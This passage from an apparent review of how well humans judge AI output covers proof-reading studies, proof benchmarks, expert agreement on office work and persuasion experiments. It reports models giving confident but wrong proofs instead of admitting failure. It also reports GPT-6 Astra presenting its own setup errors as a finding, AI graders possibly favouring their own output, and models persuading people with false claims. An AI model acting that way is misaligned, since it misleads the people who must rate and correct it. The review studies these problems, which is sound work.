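Inglis and Alcock recorded participants' eye movements with cameras hidden in the screen. Undergraduates spent 55% of their reading time on formulae and mathematicians 45%. Both groups looked at the formulae for about six minutes in total across six arguments, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, by roughly two minutes as calculated from these percentages.

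Most of the logic is in the words. In the converse argument, "n² is a multiple of 3" is a legitimate assumption and the calculation from n = 3m is correct, so a reader who checks only the algebra will find nothing wrong. The mistake is in the word "then", which means that the second statement follows from the first.

Mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines more often, about 79 times per argument compared with 53 for undergraduates. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines, as one would expect if they were checking whether each line followed from the one before.

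Inglis and Alcock tested that interpretation on the faulty proof that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. One line of the proof states that every number with this remainder is divisible by a prime with the same remainder. The number 9 is a counterexample, because it leaves a remainder of 1 but its only prime factor, 3, does not. Inglis and Alcock counted how often readers went back one line and then returned. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times where a line needed a reason than where it didn't, and undergraduates 5.0 more times.

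That result is suggestive, but six of the eight classified steps needed a reason, so a reader who went back equally often at every step would also have shown a difference. Mathematicians also went back more often in general. The eye movements can't show what a reader was thinking, or whether students would catch more errors if told to read the words more carefully.

Experts may not describe their own methods accurately. Several of Weber's mathematicians said they first skim a proof for its overall structure. In Inglis and Alcock's study, however, half the reading time had passed, on average, before mathematicians looked at the last line, and one who claimed to skim first had not done so. Selden and Selden's students also said they checked proofs carefully, step by step, but their verdicts didn't reflect this. Developers who write instructions for raters should therefore be wary of relying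 only on what good raters say they do.

### What mathematicians disagree about

Five of Inglis and Alcock's 12 mathematicians rejected the valid proof, and the group split six to six on a short argument about the integral of 1/x. Some objections were about style, such as one mathematician's view that the valid proof had most of the right ingredients but in the wrong order. Others were more substantial, since the argument about the integral relies on "properties of e" without defining the exponential function or the logarithm, and some definitions of these might already assume what it sets out to prove.

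Weber's interviews explain the disagreement over the missing reason. All eight mathematicians saw that the gap could be filled with the theorem that if a prime divides a product, it divides at least one of the factors. But they disagreed about whether a student could take that theorem for granted. Five rejected the argument, two accepted it, and one couldn't decide without knowing what the class had covered.

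Disagreements like these are a problem for anyone who needs a single reference label, but clear instructions about which steps a proof may leave out could settle many of them. Those instructions would not have helped an undergraduate who thought the converse argument was complete.

Even mathematicians don't verify every statement in a proof. Weber also gave them more advanced arguments, supposedly submitted to a journal by other mathematicians. None of the eight specialised in number theory, and four couldn't determine whether one step in a published number-theory proof was justified. Across all the arguments, they accepted 122 of 225 statements immediately and without comment. They accepted another 19 after trying examples, and in two of these cases they tried only one. After working out only that 3² + 1 = 10, one mathematician accepted the claim that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves a remainder of 2 when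 divided by 8, for any even a.

The claim is true, and knowing which examples are representative is part of a mathematician's expertise. Checking statements against such examples is efficient when most of the statements in a proof are sound, but riskier when the author produces false ones that look routine.

Six of the eight mathematicians also told Weber that they would check a colleague's proof differently from a student's. Four were more inclined to assume that an odd-looking step was wrong if a student had written it. One said, "There is something about trusting the source." A language model can write a faulty proof in a professional style, and a reader who takes that style as a sign of competence may assume that an odd-looking step is correct.

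### Grading proofs written by models

Such trust is risky because a model's proof can be convincing but wrong. For *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) collected 77 research-level problems and had each problem's author grade the models' answers. When models were stuck, they almost never said so, and usually gave a convincing but incorrect proof instead. Ten percent of the answers showed a fundamental misunderstanding of a mathematical concept. The best model in the updated results, GPT-5.4, solved 49% of the problems completely.

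In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges graded 5,062 AI-written proofs, mostly for school-level competition problems. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it, so they were experts in competition problems but not necessarily in doctoral-level mathematics. They labelled 43% of the proofs correct. About a tenth of the proofs had two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them.

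If their errors were independent, each judge was wrong about 5% of the time, as Dekoninck and colleagues calculate. But the coordinator who reviewed the disagreements found that most of them arose because a judge had overlooked an error, and that can only happen with a faulty proof. Suppose that this explains every disagreement, that 57% of the proofs are faulty and that each judge misses the error in a share m of them. Then

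0.57 × 2m(1 − m) = 0.096

which gives m = 0.09. In other words, each judge would accept about 9% of faulty proofs.

The rate could be higher if some errors are much harder to see than others. Suppose a third of the faulty proofs contain an error that each judge has a 50% chance of missing, and the rest are obviously wrong. The judges would still agree about 90% of the time, but each would accept 17% of the faulty proofs, and both would accept the same 8%, which double grading would never reveal.

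The judges also had help from official solutions, when these were available, and could decline to grade a proof that was too convoluted. After the first few hundred proofs, they received an AI-written summary of possible problems. Judges reported that the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. Dekoninck and colleagues found no significant change in how often the judges agreed with the model that wrote the summaries, which is some evidence that the summaries didn't simply pull the judges towards the model's verdicts.

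Agreement was similar for university-level proofs. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), two annotators with doctorates in mathematics or comparable qualifications independently graded 180 AI-written answers to textbook problems. They agreed on whether to accept an answer 89.4% of the time (kappa 0.77). When both rejected an answer, they named the same step as the first error only 52.8% of the time, or 76.9% if neighbouring steps count as a match. The physicists in the previous section also found it easier to agree that a solution was wrong than where it went wrong.

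In IMProofBench, graders scored overall progress from 0 to 3, and repeated grades agreed about 90% of the time in a small check. Kappa for the physicians in HealthBench was only about 0.36, so experts appear to agree much more on proofs than on medical answers. But the tasks differ in other ways, and the mathematicians could work from precise definitions or a reference solution.

Grading to this standard takes a lot of time. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 experts with at least some doctoral-level coursework to grade more than 1,300 proofs. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The work took over 1,000 hours, or about 45 minutes of expert time per proof.

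The QEDBench graders passed 67.7% of the proofs. Many of the failed proofs in analysis had a sound structure but one or two subtle, fatal gaps. In a problem about algorithms on arbitrary graphs, the models' proofs assumed that the graph was finite so that the argument would terminate. The rest of such a proof can be correct, and a grader who checks only the written steps may not notice that it covers only some of the cases.

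Checking the final answer doesn't establish that the reasoning is valid. On competition problems with a numerical or algebraic answer, Dekoninck and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30% of its accuracy when its reasoning also had to be correct, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8%. A program that compares final answers would have missed most of the difference between the two models.

### Replacing the vote with a proof checker

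A formal proof checker examines the argument itself. The author writes the theorem and the proof in a language such as Lean, which requires every step to be stated. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results according to fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

The kernel would reject the students' converse argument at its second line. The assumption that n² is a multiple of 3 gives a whole number m with n² = 3m, and the author would have to justify writing n = 3m instead. The kernel would also reject the argument with the missing reason until its author cited the theorem about primes and products. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, contains that theorem, so the repaired proof would pass. A teacher could still object that the class hadn't covered the theorem, but nobody would need to vote on whether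 the conclusion followed.

The length of a proof limits a computer checking it much less than it limits a human reader. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Alpöge found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof filled 17 million lines of Lean, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). At one line a second for eight hours a day, a person would need about 590 days just to read it.

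The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct on November 21, after several independent checks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes Michael Rubinstein's computer checks, which also confirmed a 76,000-line version that followed the first by five days. No rater had to decide whether millions of steps looked convincing, and neither Alpöge's reputation nor Claude's prose style could affect the result.

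People still have to trust the checking software, but they can inspect a small kernel far more thoroughly than a huge proof, and they can run the proof through a separately written checker. They also need to check that the author hasn't added an assumption or left a step unfinished. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, including the placeholder it uses for missing proofs.

Formal proofs used to be much harder for models than ordinary ones. On problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, Dekoninck and colleagues found in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved four times as many in ordinary language as the best formal model did in Lean. Formal methods have improved a great deal since then, as the Riemann proof shows. Because the kernel checks proofs automatically, developers can also use the result as a training reward.

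### What people still have to judge

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. If the author wants to prove "if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n" but accidentally types the converse, "if 3 divides n, then 3 divides n²", Lean will accept a correct proof of the converse. A rater who sees only the word "verified" will then make the same mistake as the students, taking a proof of the converse for a proof of the intended theorem.

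Other mismatches are harder to spot. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 as natural numbers gives 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may change its meaning. An author can also include contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows, so the theorem is worthless.

For the Riemann hypothesis, this check is fairly manageable. Mathlib's formal statement is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes the point 1, where mathematicians leave the function undefined but Lean has to assign it a value. A reader must understand that convention and check the definition of the zeta function, but that is far less work than reading 17 million lines. A new research problem may involve many unfamiliar definitions, and few people may know both the subject and Lean well enough to check them.

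A checker also can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving, or whether its proof helps anyone understand it. All eight of Weber's mathematicians wanted more from a proof than assurance that it was correct, and three said they were often more interested in its ideas than in its validity. Experts differ on these matters. The IMProofBench graders, who agreed well on overall progress, were less consistent in deciding whether a model's answer contained useful reasoning or a key insight.

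## Professional work: how far experts agree with each other

Studies of professional work mostly measure agreement between experts rather than accuracy, because there is no answer key to check the experts' judgments against. A proof checker can determine whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, but no similar tool exists for a legal memo, a sales forecast or a set of slides. The usual standard for such work is the judgment of someone who does it for a living.

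### An hour for each comparison

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of how well models do real office work. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote the tasks based on their own jobs. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a video. Each task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

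Other professionals from the same occupation graded the results. They saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled products, ranked the products and explained their choices. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Experts took 109 minutes the first time they graded a given task, more than a quarter of the time needed to do the work. Removing the labels didn't always hide the source, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

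When two experts graded the same product, their agreement was 70.8%. Agreement between the experts and an automated grader based on GPT-5 was 65.7%. Both figures include partial credit for ties, so they aren't the share of identical verdicts.

### What 71% means when ties count half

Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict H as 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie. For two experts,

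agreement = average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

The agreement score gives full credit when two experts reach the same verdict, half credit when one calls a tie and the other picks a winner, and no credit when they pick opposite winners. The experts fell 29.2 points short of perfect agreement. That shortfall could mean that they picked opposite winners in 29.2% of comparisons, that one called a tie and the other picked a winner in 58.4%, or some mix of the two.

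Agreement of 70.8% would imply an accuracy of 82%, but only if the experts' errors were independent and there were no ties. The looser limit requires neither condition and puts their average accuracy at no more than 85.4%, with the same half credit for ties.

The half-credit rule also affects the chance level. If two people vote at random, each calling a tie with probability t and otherwise choosing either side equally often, their expected agreement is (1 + t²)/2. That is 50.5% if a tenth of the verdicts are ties and 55.6% if a third are. The automated grader is five points behind the experts, but its margin over chance is only two-thirds to three-quarters of theirs.

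Chance agreement rises much more when one side usually wins. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the professional's only 12.5% of the time. Ignoring ties, two people voting at random at that rate would agree 78% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the least capable models, and attribute this to those models' work being easier to tell apart from a professional's. They are probably right, but agreement would have been higher for those models even if the graders had voted at random at the same rates.

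The same problem would affect agreement figures for the Remote Labor Index, where human evaluators compare AI agents' freelance projects with a paid professional's work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent when the index launched did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects. An evaluator who rejected all of that agent's work would have matched the official verdict 97.5% of the time. Claude Fable 5, now the best agent, has reached 15.8%, so rejecting all of its work would match only about 84% of the verdicts.

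Another part of GDPval gives better evidence that experts reverse each other's verdicts. Patwardhan and colleagues took comparisons that GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts how serious the failure was. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the human's. In about 29%, the expert judged the model's work bad or catastrophic, and in nearly half, acceptable but weaker than the human's.

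The 23% could be too high or too low as an estimate of how often experts reverse each other. The new experts couldn't choose a tie, so some who saw no difference may have picked the model. But that option was worded as disagreement with the original grader, and some may have been reluctant to contradict a colleague.

### Long research reports

GDPval's published results cover models from 2025. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's work 47.6% of the time. Newer models are stronger, and experts may find it harder to agree when both products are good. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. The team hired five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, to judge long AI-written reports on computer science questions. For each question, an expert spent 45 to 50 minutes reading three reports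 and awarding gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed.

Two experts ranked every set, which gave 600 pairs of reports with two verdicts each. The verdicts matched on 55.0% of the pairs. This is much lower than GDPval's 71%, but here a pair counted as a full disagreement if one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner.

Hwang and colleagues say that half credit for disagreements that involve a tie would raise the experts' agreement to 82.9%. That can't be right, because half credit would give at most 77.5%, even if every disagreement involved a tie. Full credit could give 82.9%. If they used full credit, the experts picked opposite winners on 17.1% of pairs, and GDPval's scoring method would put the experts' agreement at about 69%, almost the same as the professionals'.

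Expert agreement was 73.1% when comparing the best system with the worst, and 55.3% when comparing the best with the second best. The 600 pairs cover 15 possible match-ups, so if they were spread evenly, each match-up has only about 40 pairs and each percentage has a margin of error of around 15 points. Some of the difference could therefore be luck. Agreement across all six systems was no higher than for the top two, even though the full set included many unequal match-ups. Still, the result fits Stiennon and colleagues' finding that raters of short summaries agreed more on easier pairs.

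In a smaller follow-up, before choosing an overall winner, the experts also marked irrelevant passages in each report, rated whether it covered everything they expected, and checked whether the cited sources supported its main claims. One expert's overall preferences most closely followed their own ratings for relevance and coverage. Another gave much more weight to whether the claims had support, so two such experts could agree on every criterion and still prefer different reports.

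Hwang and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from experts' personal ideas of a good answer. This is plausible, but the follow-up is weak evidence for it. Each expert judged only five to ten questions, which they had chosen or written themselves. The expert who cared most about citations may have had questions on which citations mattered more.

### Experts and planted errors

Planted faults, like the bugs that McAleese and colleagues had inserted into code, can show how often experts miss something. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested whether people notice the system's mistakes. Twelve people first scored 12 videos on ten qualities on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each one from 1 to 5, and could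 revise their own scores.

Dong and colleagues replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones that differed by at least two points, and 26 of the false scores remained after they discarded unsuitable cases. In the instructions, they warned raters that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors.

| AI score shown to raters | Share of ratings that disagreed with it |
| --- | --- |
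| Correct | 10% |
| Planted, any size | 44% |
| Planted, wrong by 2 points | 29% |
| Planted, wrong by 3 points | 41% |
| Planted, wrong by 4 points | 55% |

Some videos were shown with a score that was wrong by four points, the largest error possible on a five-point scale. Even then, 45% of the ratings either accepted the false score or were neutral.

Under signal detection theory, the 44% and 10% give a d′ of 1.13, which implies 79% accuracy in pairwise comparisons. Using the full range of agreement ratings, Dong and colleagues found that a planted error received a lower rating than a correct score 77% of the time. Both figures come from the same ratings, so their closeness supports the bell-curve assumption but doesn't show how accurately people would compare two assessments side by side.

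These planted errors were probably easier to catch than many real ones, because Dong and colleagues excluded any that required knowledge from outside the video. They call their raters experts, and all had at least an undergraduate degree and some teaching experience. But each rated videos in physics, biology, mathematics and computer science, and few people are specialists in all four. The reference scores came from one researcher who had read the AI's comments, though the 77% barely changed when Dong and colleagues used the raters' own unassisted scores instead.

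Raters rarely changed their own scores. They revised 21% of them when the AI's score was deliberately false and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad assessment without changing their own rating. I think this is mostly good behaviour, since someone who has already scored a video has no reason to change that score after seeing a false one from an AI. But it makes revisions a weak indicator of a bad assessment. Asking raters directly whether they agree with the assessment is a much better indicator (44% against 10%).

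The raters also agreed more with each other after seeing the AI's comments, with Krippendorff's alpha rising from 0.38 to 0.50. Dong and colleagues treat this as independent evidence that the system helps, but twelve people who read the same comments will tend to agree more even if the comments are wrong. The raters' average error also fell from 0.87 points to 0.73, though the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points against references that did not use the AI's comments. No control group scored the videos twice without help, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

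### Epoch AI's own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks that its own staff do regularly, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Graders judged the work against a list of requirements that set out Epoch's standards for employees. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). This still counted as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

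GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A grader who read only the write-up might well have found this interesting. To catch the error, they would have to look at how the experiment was set up.

Another model, Claude Fable 5.1, drew a chart crammed with information, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. Anyone would notice the extra information, but a reader who wanted all the data in one place might have preferred the model's chart. That disagreement is about standards, and Epoch can settle it only because it has a house style.

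Epoch tested six newer models in November, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, not even the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark results. If models graded such work in place of Epoch's staff, they might favour their own output. GDPval's automated grader, made by OpenAI, agreed less with experts when it graded strong OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses.

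Lower agreement alone doesn't show why the grader differed from the experts. The grader may have missed faults in the work of closely related models, or given weight to different qualities.

### Three reasons experts disagree

Two experts comparing two pieces of work may disagree because one expert missed a fault, because they have different standards, or because the pieces are about equally good. Only a missed fault means that one of the experts made a mistake. Researchers could distinguish these causes by having the experts judge the same pair again some weeks later, or by showing them each other's reasons.

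| Cause | The same expert judges the pair again | The experts read each other's reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed fault | Changes the verdict if the miss was careless, repeats it if the expert lacked the knowledge | The expert who missed the fault usually changes sides |
| Different standards | Usually gives the same verdict | Both usually keep their verdicts |
| Equally good work | Often gives a different verdict | Either may change sides, or both may settle on a tie |

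Suppose two experts agree on 71% of pairs and neither calls ties. If 58% of the pairs are equally good and the experts effectively choose at random on those, each expert would also repeat only 71% of their own verdicts when judging the same pairs again. If the disagreements all come from stable differences in standards, each would repeat nearly all of them. Having experts repeat a sample of GDPval's comparisons would help show which explanation is closer to the truth, but it would be expensive because each comparison takes over an hour.

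Reading the graders' reasons takes less work, since GDPval's graders already wrote detailed justifications. Patwardhan and colleagues used these to classify why models lost, and they could also be used to study why graders disagreed. If one grader rejects a budget because a total is wrong and the other never mentions the total, the second probably missed it. If both mention it but one cares more about the layout, they have different standards. Graders' standards could often differ in this way on GDPval, where Claude did best on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy.

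Hwang and colleagues tested a similar exchange of reasons, with an AI judge in place of a second expert. They showed experts 151 cases where the expert and the AI disagreed about whether a passage was relevant, with the AI's reasoning when available. The experts could keep their own answer, switch to the AI's, or call the difference subjective. They kept their own answer 15–17% of the time. They often switched on questions near their field, but were more likely to call the difference subjective on questions they had written themselves.

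The experts may have switched because they recognised faults they had missed. But they switched more often where they knew less, so they may sometimes have been deferring to a confident explanation. Researchers could test for this by including some false explanations and counting how many experts accept them, much as Dong and colleagues did with false scores.

Examining disagreement between experts can't reveal a fault that they all miss. In one of the EduPanel videos, on meiosis (the cell division that produces eggs and sperm), the narrator says that DNA is copied during a stage called prophase I, but it is copied earlier, before the division begins. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored the video alone, although the AI flagged the error. One rater commented that they didn't know enough to judge.

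## Persuasion: predicting and resisting convincing arguments

The narrator of the meiosis video misled all 12 raters, presumably without meaning to. A model can also argue deliberately for a false answer, and a rater then has to stay accurate despite its arguments. Resisting persuasion is a different ability from predicting which message will persuade other people, as campaign consultants do, and researchers have measured the two separately. The reference label for a prediction is the message's measured effect in an experiment, and for resistance it is usually the right answer to a quiz question.

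### Guessing which message works

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested 172 short messages about 21 political issues. One argued that legalising marijuana would increase drug-related crime, and another that it would free up money for testing rape kits. According to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*, 23,167 Americans took part. The researchers measured each message's effect by comparing the opinions of participants who had read it with those of participants who had read no message.

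Broockman and colleagues then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the effects. The practitioners made about 15 predictions each, and the members of the public about three. Of the practitioners, 65% had worked in politics for more than a decade and 91% had helped to develop political messages. Both groups did "barely better than chance", which would be just above zero after correction for guessing. So did self-described experts on an issue and the most experienced practitioners.

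Unlike practitioners, lay people overestimated how easy the public is to persuade. Once Broockman and colleagues corrected for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than lay people's. Someone who overestimates every effect by three points will have larger errors but will still rank the messages correctly, and choosing between two messages requires only the ranking.

Noise in the reference labels may explain some of the poor performance. The experiment collected 67,215 responses, or at most about 390 per message. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, chance alone would typically shift the measured difference between two messages by about two points. Two messages whose true effects differ by one point would then rank in the wrong order about a third of the time, and even a perfect forecaster would appear wrong on those. Statistical adjustments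 can reduce this noise. Because the noise affects both groups, it can't explain why a decade in politics gave practitioners so little advantage over lay people.

### Why experience may teach so little

Campaign consultants get less useful feedback on their predictions than weather forecasters, who learn the next day whether it rained. A consultant gets one election result, which depends on dozens of ads, the opponent and the economy, and can't tell from it whether a particular message helped. The traditional alternative is to show an ad to a focus group of 10 or 15 people, which is far too few to measure a small effect.

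Lessons from one election may also be wrong for the next. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed tests of 617 ads from 51 Democratic campaigns in 2018 and 2020. Ads about issues were highly effective in the 2018 congressional races but didn't have the same effect on votes in 2020, as Lempinen (2024) reports in *Deep data—and big money—are driving a new era in political advertising*. Campaigns can now test an ad on thousands of viewers, often within 24 hours, and use the results to choose which ad to run. But testing may not improve their intuition if what works keeps changing.

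Slow feedback doesn't seem to be the whole problem, because people who test web pages get quick feedback and still predicted poorly in one study. They can show two versions of a page to random visitors and learn which one sells more. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) gave practitioners in this field 50 such pairs, each with a statistically significant winner, and they were right 48.5% of the time. With 50 pairs, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 38% to 58%. The provider of the tests may also have been more likely to publish surprising results, which would make the pairs harder than average.

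These practitioners agreed with one another far more often than they were right. Their kappa of 0.53 means that two of them would pick the same page about 76% of the time. The formula for independent errors would turn that into an accuracy of 86%, nearly 40 points too high. Pooling their votes didn't help either, and the majority verdict of 15 experts was right on 24 of the 50 pairs. When the correlation between experts' votes is ρ, n experts are worth about

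n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ was 0.54, so the 15 experts were worth fewer than two.

In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford reports from an interview with Broockman that political practitioners didn't agree with one another. This suggests that their errors were mostly random, unlike the systematic errors of the web practitioners.

Experts do better in some studies. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and lay people predicted the effects of seven messages about wearing masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the lay people, and the forecasts correlated with the results. But all three groups overestimated the effects, so the experts may have been more accurate mainly because they predicted smaller effects for every message, as the political practitioners did. Seven messages are too few to show whether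 the experts could tell good messages from bad ones in general.

### Arguing for right and wrong answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested resistance with a quiz of ten two-option questions. The 888 quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and the others discussed each question in a chat with either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A random draw decided whether the adviser argued for the right answer or the wrong one. Human advisers earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. The instructions banned web searches and warned quiz takers that the advice might not be helpful. A follow-up with some different questions used DeepSeek v3 as the adviser.

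| Adviser | Accuracy alone | Adviser argues for the right answer | Adviser argues for the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

These figures measure how well people answered questions with an adviser, not how well they rated finished answers. Accuracy, corrected for guessing, was 0.40 for people working alone, 0.65 when Claude argued for the right answer, and 0.10 when it argued for the wrong one.

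The adviser was honest about half the time, so the average of the two conditions shows the overall effect of the advice. Average accuracy was 70.2% with human advisers, the same as with no adviser, and 68.8% with Claude. Quiz takers moved towards whatever the adviser argued for, and they didn't spot false arguments well enough to benefit overall. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a finding by Danry and colleagues that misleading explanations can persuade people more than accurate ones.

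One question was whether Darwin made his scientific voyage on the Beagle. Claude, arguing for the wrong answer, told a quiz taker that Darwin had sailed on the Endeavour and that the Beagle was Captain Cook's ship. Claude had swapped the two ships, and someone who vaguely remembered both names might well have believed it.

Asking for evidence didn't necessarily help either. Another quiz taker discussed with Claude whether Luther was the first name of the man who began the Reformation in Germany. Claude said it was and mentioned historical documents. When the quiz taker asked which ones, Claude named the register of a monastery in Erfurt.

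Quiz takers became more suspicious of Claude over the ten questions. When it argued for a wrong answer, the rate at which they chose that answer fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their trust in its correct arguments did not decline significantly. People who stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice 60.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 72.6% before. Knowing the answer to one question apparently made them more careful on others. A rater who sees unlabelled answers from many models has less chance to learn which model to distrust.

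### How accuracy falls below chance

A rater who knows nothing about a question and has no reason to favour either answer will be right half the time. To do worse than chance, the rater needs a reason to choose the wrong answer, such as a persuasive argument for it.

If quiz takers either knew an answer or guessed, their corrected score of 0.40 means they knew about 40% of the answers. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 55.1%. If nobody abandoned an answer they knew, people were right on only about a quarter of the questions they would otherwise have guessed. That is well below chance, but the answers they knew kept their overall score above 50%.

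More generally, if a person knows a share k of the answers and a false argument convinces them on a share s of the rest, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)(1 − s)/2

If nobody is convinced, s is zero and accuracy can't fall below 50%. For Claude, s was about one half. At that rate, accuracy falls below 50% when k is less than one third, which is when people would score less than 67% alone. A GPQA non-expert, with a k of 0.12, would be right 34% of the time.

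This calculation is only a rough guide, because Claude probably talked some people out of answers they half knew, and an argument about graduate chemistry may be more or less convincing than one about Darwin's ship. The quiz takers also saw an argument for only one answer, but a rater comparing two answers often reads a case for each. If the two cases are equally convincing, they should roughly cancel out, and the rater will rely on what they already know. This is part of the reason for having models debate in front of a judge. Accuracy falls below chance only if the wrong answer is usually the more convincing one.

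### More claims, more of them false

Political opinions have no reference label, but the factual claims used to defend them can be checked. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with a control group's. A model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

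Telling the model to use facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. It also lowered the share of accurate claims for some models. That share fell from 78% to 62% for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

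Selecting for persuasion had a similar but smaller effect. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. With the open-weight Llama models, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, even though the reward model was not trained to prefer false claims.

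Conversations in the average condition contained 5.6 checkable claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. Those in the most persuasive conditions contained 22.1, with 29.7% inaccurate. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation therefore rose from about one to between six and seven.

The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, not the cause of the extra persuasion. After allowing for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that conversations with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive. They also told one Llama model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The distinction hardly matters for a rater's accuracy, because false claims can do harm even if they are only about as persuasive as true ones.

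### Faster than the best debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with stronger models in a newer series of experiments. It compared AI systems with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

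*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found almost no such advantage when it pooled older studies that directly compared models with people (an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations). Format probably explains part of the contrast, since a conversation with a model was 41–52% more persuasive than a written message from one in the 2025 British experiments. The models in the 2026 experiments were also newer.

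Speed and length seem to account for most of the AI's advantage over debaters. The AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had extra coaching. Shorter answers might make raters harder to mislead, although even with these limits the AI was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

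The coaching also tested whether feedback helps. For eight hours, 43 debaters studied how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion and what the AI would have written instead. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. Eight hours is a short course, and one person's change of mind is a noisy signal, but prompt feedback clearly doesn't make debaters much more persuasive quickly.

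Participants could barely tell when an adviser's claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the adviser had lied or made things up. They felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is reassuring about elections but not about ratings, because raters vote within minutes of reading an answer.

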